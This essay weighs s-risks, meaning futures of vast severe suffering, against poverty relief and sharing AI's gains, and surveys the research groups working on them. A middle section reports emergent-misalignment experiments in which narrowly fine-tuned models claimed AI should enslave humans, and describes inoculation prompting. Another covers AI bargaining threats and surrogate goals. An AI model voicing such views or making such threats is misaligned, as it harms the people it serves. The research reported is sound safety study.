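Severe suffering is the kind people would give up almost anything to end, such as the suffering that bad burns or untreated cancer pain can cause. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) defines s-risks as risks of suffering far beyond any in Earth's history. Max Daniel's talk *S-risks* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017) adds that the suffering must be severe, so mild headaches would not qualify, however many there were.

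The likelihood of an s-risk depends heavily on the definition. In its 2022 profile *‘S-risks’*, 80,000 Hours considers it very likely that the future will contain some suffering, potentially far more than Earth has seen, because there may be so many more individuals. But many people use the term only for outcomes worse than human extinction, which 80,000 Hours guesses are very unlikely, much less likely than extinction.

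*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classifies s-risks as a kind of existential risk, a category that covers human extinction and the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Baumann points out that an s-risk can occur without either. A civilisation could flourish for millions of years while relying on the work of digital minds that suffer.

### How it could happen

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* groups the possible causes of s-risks by whether anyone intends the harm. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a side effect, as it is on a factory farm. A future civilisation might force digital minds to do its computing, or simulate evolution in such detail that the simulated animals feel pain. In an agential s-risk, someone causes suffering on purpose, out of cruelty or revenge, or to carry out a threat. A natural s-risk occurs without anyone acting; for example, animals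 on many other planets might live with as much hunger and disease as wild animals on Earth.

Making AI care about human values would prevent some of these outcomes but could make others more likely. An AI that almost learns to prevent suffering might, through one error, learn to increase it, whereas an AI that ignores suffering has no reason to seek it. A similar but harmless error happened at OpenAI, where a bug trained a language model to produce the kind of text that people rated worst. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore doubts that ordinary work on AI alignment reliably reduces s-risks, though it accepts that an uncontrolled AI could also be very dangerous.

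### Research on malicious AI

One of the Center on Long-Term Risk's two main research programmes, described in its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, studies how language models acquire traits such as spite, sadism and eagerness to punish. An AI indifferent to people might kill them for their resources, but a sadistic one could do something worse by making them suffer severely.

Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues produced the best-known result in *Research*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of its publications. They gave language models extra training in one narrow task, writing insecure computer code. The models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. Some models did so up to half the time. *Nature* published the work in 2026. A researcher later trained GPT-4.1 only to express unpopular tastes in things such as music and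 architecture, and about 16 per cent of its answers to the same test questions were misaligned.

The center's researchers also developed a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for an unwanted trait during training and stop asking afterwards. Suppose every training example is in Spanish and in capital letters, but the developers want only the capitals. They add the instruction "speak Spanish" to each example. Once they remove the instruction, the model answers in English but still uses capitals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), Anthropic found that the method prevented some misbehaviour in its own tests. The center's researchers have since found that prompts resembling the original instruction can bring the unwanted trait back.

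These experiments are good evidence that bad traits can spread through a model in ways its developers did not expect, but much weaker evidence about whether a powerful AI would want to cause vast suffering. Any developer would want to avoid such traits, so other laboratories might well do much of this research anyway. In 2026 the center decided to concentrate on malevolent personas, the part of the work that matters most for s-risks.

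### Preventing conflict between AI systems

The center's other programme concerns bargaining. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a prize, and neither learns of the other's commitment until it is too late. If the prize is worth 100 and fighting destroys 80 of it, they have 20 left to divide, or 10 each.

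Such a conflict could cause severe suffering because an effective threat targets whatever the other side values most. If an AI cared about people, its opponent might threaten to torture them. *CLR's work on multi-agent systems* notes that intelligent parties can end up fighting even when a deal would be better for all of them, partly because they are unsure of each other's resolve.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. DiGiovanni studies "safe" Pareto improvements, which change how the parties bargain so that all of them benefit, whatever strategies they began with. The two AIs could agree to simulate their war and honour the result. If the simulation ended in a draw, each might get 50 instead of 10.

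Another method is to give an AI a surrogate goal. Suppose an AI protects people, and its designers make it care slightly more about protecting a store of worthless digital tokens. An extortionist would then do better to threaten the tokens than the people, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat.

Making conflict less damaging could tempt each side to demand more, as insurance can make a driver careless. DiGiovanni's main answer is that a party should make the same demands it would make if the other side had refused the arrangement. It is still unclear exactly when each party would want to join. DiGiovanni also expects advanced AIs to use these methods by default, so the research would help mainly if early systems or their owners were about to rule out the methods by mistake.

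Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports a February workshop on what to ask of AI companies, an April research agenda, and initial tests of whether current models endorse unwise commitments. The center says a staff shortage is holding the work back, and it arranged a four-week course for August to find recruits. Nobody can yet test whether these ideas would stop powerful AIs from fighting, but the ideas would be useful to anyone who wanted to prevent a war, including people who have never heard of s-risks.

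### Values and institutions

Magnus Vinding, the other co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, thinks altruists pay too much attention to AI design. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, he argues that AI could gain power over many decades and this power could be spread among countless systems. In that case, improving laws, diplomatic relations and public values might be more useful than working on AI design, because these would affect many systems at once.

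The Center for Reducing Suffering mostly produces books, essays and courses. Its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) announced a second introductory fellowship on s-risks, weekly online articles and a new book by Vinding. The group wanted to raise $200,000, enough to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff. It is almost impossible to measure how much suffering its readers and fellows will prevent, even though the group can easily count them.

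### Animals and possible digital minds

Work on animals has more visible results. Campaigns against cages have already changed the lives of many millions of hens, and the Shrimp Welfare Project gives producers equipment that stuns shrimp before slaughter. In *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*, 80,000 Hours ranks factory farming roughly level with smaller existential risks, such as nuclear weapons, but below the risks from AI.

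Work on digital minds, meaning computer systems that have experiences, is much newer. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 researchers and forecasters when such minds might exist. The median estimates were a 20 per cent chance by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2050. If the first digital mind were an AI system created by 2040, the median respondent expected digital minds collectively to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of its creation. Respondents disagreed about whether the minds' lives would be good or bad overall, but leaned slightly towards good.

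Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously. *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* says the usual argument for expecting vast numbers of digital minds is underdeveloped. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, says there is "zero evidence" that today's systems are conscious. The philosopher Robert Long replied that the research Suleyman cited found no obvious technical barrier to building conscious systems soon, according to *Digital Minds in 2025* (2025). Both could be right, since Suleyman's claim is about present systems and Long's is about future ones. The neuroscientist Anil Seth goes further than Suleyman and argues that only living things can be conscious.

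So far, the field has mainly produced research, training and funding. Anthropic has begun to assess the welfare of its models. The Digital Sentience Consortium, a group of funders coordinated by Longview Philanthropy, issued the first large call for research proposals in 2025. Longview offered another round of grants in 2026, according to *Functional Emotions and the Pope’s Encyclical on AI*. *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* reports two new organisations, Reciprocal Research and Cambridge Digital Minds.

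### The case for preventing severe suffering first

In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding argues that reducing suffering deserves special priority. Some people who agree hold that no number of pleasant lives can make up for a life of agony. Others think it takes a very large amount of pleasure to compensate for suffering. A third group considers it bad to create a miserable being but not especially good to create a happy one.

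Lukas Gloor's argument relies more on arithmetic. Suppose an ordinary future contains 100 units of suffering and the worst plausible future contains a million. Removing all suffering from the ordinary future would prevent 100 units. If the chance of the worst future is 10 per cent, cutting it to 9 per cent by making an ordinary future more likely would prevent almost 10,000 units on average. In *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Gloor adds that advanced AI would probably be very good at preserving its own goals, so altruists should try to influence those goals before they become fixed.

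In reply to people who find this far-fetched, Baumann argues that suffering on a vast scale could come about in many unrelated ways. If there were 20 independent ways, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one happening would be about 2 per cent. But if each had a chance of 1 in a million, that chance would be only about 1 in 50,000. The argument therefore needs evidence that some of the scenarios are reasonably likely, not just a long list of them.

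Baumann's best evidence is factory farming, where the cheapest way to produce meat causes immense suffering as a side effect. Brian Tomasik, one of the first writers on s-risks, worried that a powerful AI might similarly run huge numbers of computations that suffer, because they were useful. Factory farming shows that wealthy and fairly kind societies can inflict immense suffering on beings that have no say. We can learn much less from it about digital minds, because nobody knows whether a useful digital mind would suffer, or how hard it would be to build one that didn't.

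In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on s-risks. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people now work on AI alignment and control. In a field as small as s-risks, an extra researcher may be the first to examine an important question. But a field can also be small because most people who looked at the problem saw no way to make progress.

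### Why a fair division may not help those outside it

Suppose 100 people own equal shares of a farm with 10,000 caged hens. The Gini coefficient for ownership among these people is 0, but the hens are no better off than if one person owned the whole farm. Any improvement in the hens' lives depends on what the owners are willing to pay for.

Digital minds could themselves be part of the capital whose returns people share. Suppose every citizen receives $1,000 a year from a public fund that owns AI companies. If a law that gave AI systems rest or banned painful training methods cut the companies' profits, and therefore the payments, by a tenth, each citizen would lose $100 a year. Wide ownership would then give millions of people a financial reason to oppose the law, while the AI systems could not vote. Such a law would be even harder to pass if the public underestimated how much digital minds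 could suffer or flourish, as Caviola and Saad's respondents expected.

Sharing the gains from AI does not determine how people would treat the minds that produced them. Voters sometimes pay to help animals, as Californians did when they banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. A single owner might be kinder than the average voter, or far crueller.

### The case for sharing first

Extreme poverty already exists, and we can know that its victims suffer without a theory of consciousness. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Some remedies work well. The economist Edward Miguel and colleagues followed families in rural Kenya after a charity gave poor households about $1,000 each, and reported in 2025 that infant deaths had fallen by almost half.

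Some of the suffering that comes with poverty is also severe by any definition. In 2017, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* estimated that more than 61 million people a year experience serious suffering from illness, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. Many die without morphine, a cheap drug. The commission estimated that supplying the missing morphine would cost about $145 million a year if every country could buy it at the lowest prices. Someone who cares only about preventing agony could reasonably start by providing pain relief to these patients.

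S-risk research has no comparable results, and its effects are very hard to predict. Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for the difficulty of knowing whether an action will do more good than harm in the distant future. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that some near-term events, such as the first powerful AI locking in its goals, could settle the long-term outcome. Altruists would then need to predict only the next few decades, but they would still need to know which outcomes were more likely to lead to vast suffering.

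Researchers connected to the center have argued for helping people now. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton and colleagues consider setting aside those whom an action might help or harm in ways nobody can judge. For example, a donor who buys mosquito nets for a village clearly helps the villagers, but nobody can tell how the nets will affect people born in 10,000 years. If the donor sets those distant people aside, the nets are a good purchase. Kollin and colleagues admit that the method can rank options in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but they think a careful version avoids the worst consequences. They conclude that the method favours near-term help over efforts to shape the distant future.

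Another reason not to leave poverty to later generations is that the new wealth may not reach the poor. The center's guide suggests that future people will probably have both the means and the will to end familiar problems such as poverty, but that forecast assumes the poor will get some of this wealth. If nearly all of it went to the owners of machines, poverty could last even though the world could easily afford to end it.

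### Happiness, suffering and the priority view

Classical utilitarians give equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering. They would spend a great deal to prevent an s-risk, but if they expect the future to be mostly happy, they have even more reason to make sure that there is one. Baumann describes a rule, which he credits to Althaus, for deciding between preventing extinction and preventing s-risks. It multiplies two ratios:

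- how much more a unit of suffering matters than a unit of happiness;
- how much suffering the future will contain for each unit of happiness.

Someone who thinks suffering matters 10 times as much as happiness, and expects 1 unit of suffering for every 100 of happiness, gets a ratio of weighted suffering to happiness of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The happiness outweighs the suffering, so preventing extinction comes first. If suffering matters 1,000 times as much, the ratio is 10, and preventing s-risks comes first. Nobody has found a natural unit for comparing suffering with happiness, so people can agree on every fact about the future and still disagree about which to prevent first.

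The priority view, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. For instance, the moral value of a life might be the square root of the person's well-being. Raising one person's well-being from 4 to 9, a gain of 5, would then be as valuable as raising another's from 64 to 81, a gain of 17, because each adds 1 to the square root.

The priority view favours sharing more than classical utilitarianism does, because the poor are among the worst off. But a being in constant agony is even worse off, so someone who holds the priority view and counts animals and digital minds could put preventing severe suffering first. Unlike the strictest suffering-focused views, the priority view would still let a large enough benefit to the poor outweigh a small reduction in agony.

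### A comparison with invented numbers

Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. The benefit of a raise is then

log₂(new income ÷ old income),

which makes doubling anyone's income for a year worth 1 unit. An extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone on $1,000 a year as to someone on $100,000. For larger sums the advantage is smaller, because the recipient becomes less poor along the way. Moving $1,000 from the richer person to the poorer one gives the recipient 1 unit and costs the giver 0.0145, a ratio of 69.

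Suppose a donor has $10 million. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the size of the American population. The donor could give $1,000 each to 10,000 people who live on $1,000 a year, which would produce 10,000 units.

The donor could instead campaign for a dividend of $1,000 a year for 340 million Americans. For someone on $50,000, that is worth 0.029 units. If the campaign has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, its expected benefit from one year of dividends is about 9,700 units, almost the same as the gift. If the dividend lasted ten years, the campaign would do about ten times as much good. Sharing AI's gains by changing the law is also a gamble, and most of the benefit in this case goes to people who are not very poor.

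The expected benefit of preventing severe suffering is

fall in probability × number affected × intensity × moral weight.

Suppose the threatened disaster would put a trillion beings through a year of severe suffering each. Let the intensity be 100, so that a year of agony is as bad as 100 doublings of income are good. Let the moral weight be 0.1, to allow for doubt about whether such beings can suffer. Prevention equals the cash gift when the fall in probability is

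10,000 ÷ (1 trillion × 100 × 0.1) = 1 in a billion.

The table changes one number at a time.

| Invented assumption | Fall in probability needed to match the cash gift |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 in 1 billion |
| A billion beings affected, not a trillion | 1 in 1 million |
| A thousand trillion beings affected | 1 in 1 trillion |
| Intensity of 10, not 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| Moral weight of 0.001, not 0.1 | 1 in 10 million |

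The number affected changes the result most in the table, but the reduction in probability decides whether the work is worth doing. It is the only one of the four inputs that can be negative, because a project can backfire and raise the risk. Suppose the work has a 55 per cent chance of reducing the risk by 1 in 100 million and a 45 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The average reduction is a tenth of that, or 1 in a billion, which makes the work exactly as valuable as the cash. If the chances were 50–50, the work would be worth nothing, however many beings were at risk.

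Nobody can measure a change of 1 in a billion, and someone who wants to defend a project can keep imagining more victims until even a tiny chance of success looks worthwhile. These are good reasons to distrust the formula when it gives an enormous value to a project with no other evidence behind it, but they don't justify treating the chance as zero, since an s-risk project needs only a tiny effect to match the gift in the starting case.

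Moral views change the result less than one might expect. Someone who holds the priority view might multiply benefits to the very poor by 3 and benefits to beings in agony by 30, which would make the necessary fall 1 in 10 billion. People who believe that no amount of extra income can outweigh agony would not use the formula, but they would still have to choose between a speculative s-risk project and morphine for people who are dying now.

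### Cruel people and concentrated power

Sharing power could do more than sharing money to prevent deliberate cruelty. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), Althaus and Baumann warn that sadistic or psychopathic people could gain control of advanced technology. Psychologists find that sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and a readiness to manipulate others tend to occur together. People who enjoy hurting others may therefore be unusually eager and able to gain power.

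If 1 person in 100 is highly malevolent and such people are ten times as likely as anyone else to reach the top, they would hold about 9 per cent of top positions. If a country has a single ruler with an obedient army of machines, there is about a 9 per cent chance that a malevolent person controls everything. If 100 people share power, about nine of them are probably malevolent, but the other 91 can stop them.

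Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests for malevolence that people cannot cheat. This would be difficult because, as *What is malevolence?* points out, such traits vary by degree and can coexist with sincere moral convictions. A test would also give power to whoever ran it. Courts, elections and term limits don't require anyone to diagnose a leader, and they also protect people from rulers who are indifferent rather than malevolent.

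Equal incomes alone would offer much less protection against severe suffering, and spreading some kinds of power could increase the risk. If digital minds could suffer and anyone could run thousands of them at home, a single sadist could do great harm in private. A cash dividend carries less of this risk than giving everyone a share of unrestricted computing power.

Protecting people from AI could also conflict with protecting AI systems. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents worried that monitoring AI systems and shutting them down might harm digital minds. Others thought that well-designed AI would need less coercion, so the same research could help protect both people and AI systems.

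### When sharing wealth causes suffering

Poor people tend to buy more meat and eggs as their incomes rise, so a gift that helps them can harm animals. Suppose each of the donor's 10,000 recipients normally eats two factory-farmed chickens a year and eats 22 per cent more when their income doubles. Farmers would raise another 4,400 chickens, which would live about six weeks each, or roughly 500 years in total.

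If every moment of those lives were severe suffering, with the intensity of 100 and moral weight of 0.1 used above, the harm would be about 5,000 units, half the benefit of the gift. With an intensity of 10, the harm would be only a twentieth of the benefit. An intensity of 10 is more plausible for the whole life of a typical chicken, though not for its worst hours. Keeping people poor for the sake of chickens would be cruel, and there are better ways to help the birds, such as slower-growing breeds, stricter farming laws and cheaper substitutes for meat.

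Some of the money from AI could pay for efforts to prevent severe suffering. The 2020 Windfall Clause report proposed spending on human welfare, but a fund's founders could also let it help animals or study digital minds. If Sanders's fund ever paid out $350 billion a year, setting aside 1 per cent, or $3.5 billion, would cost each American about $10 a year. By comparison, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering together asked donors for $600,000 for 2026.
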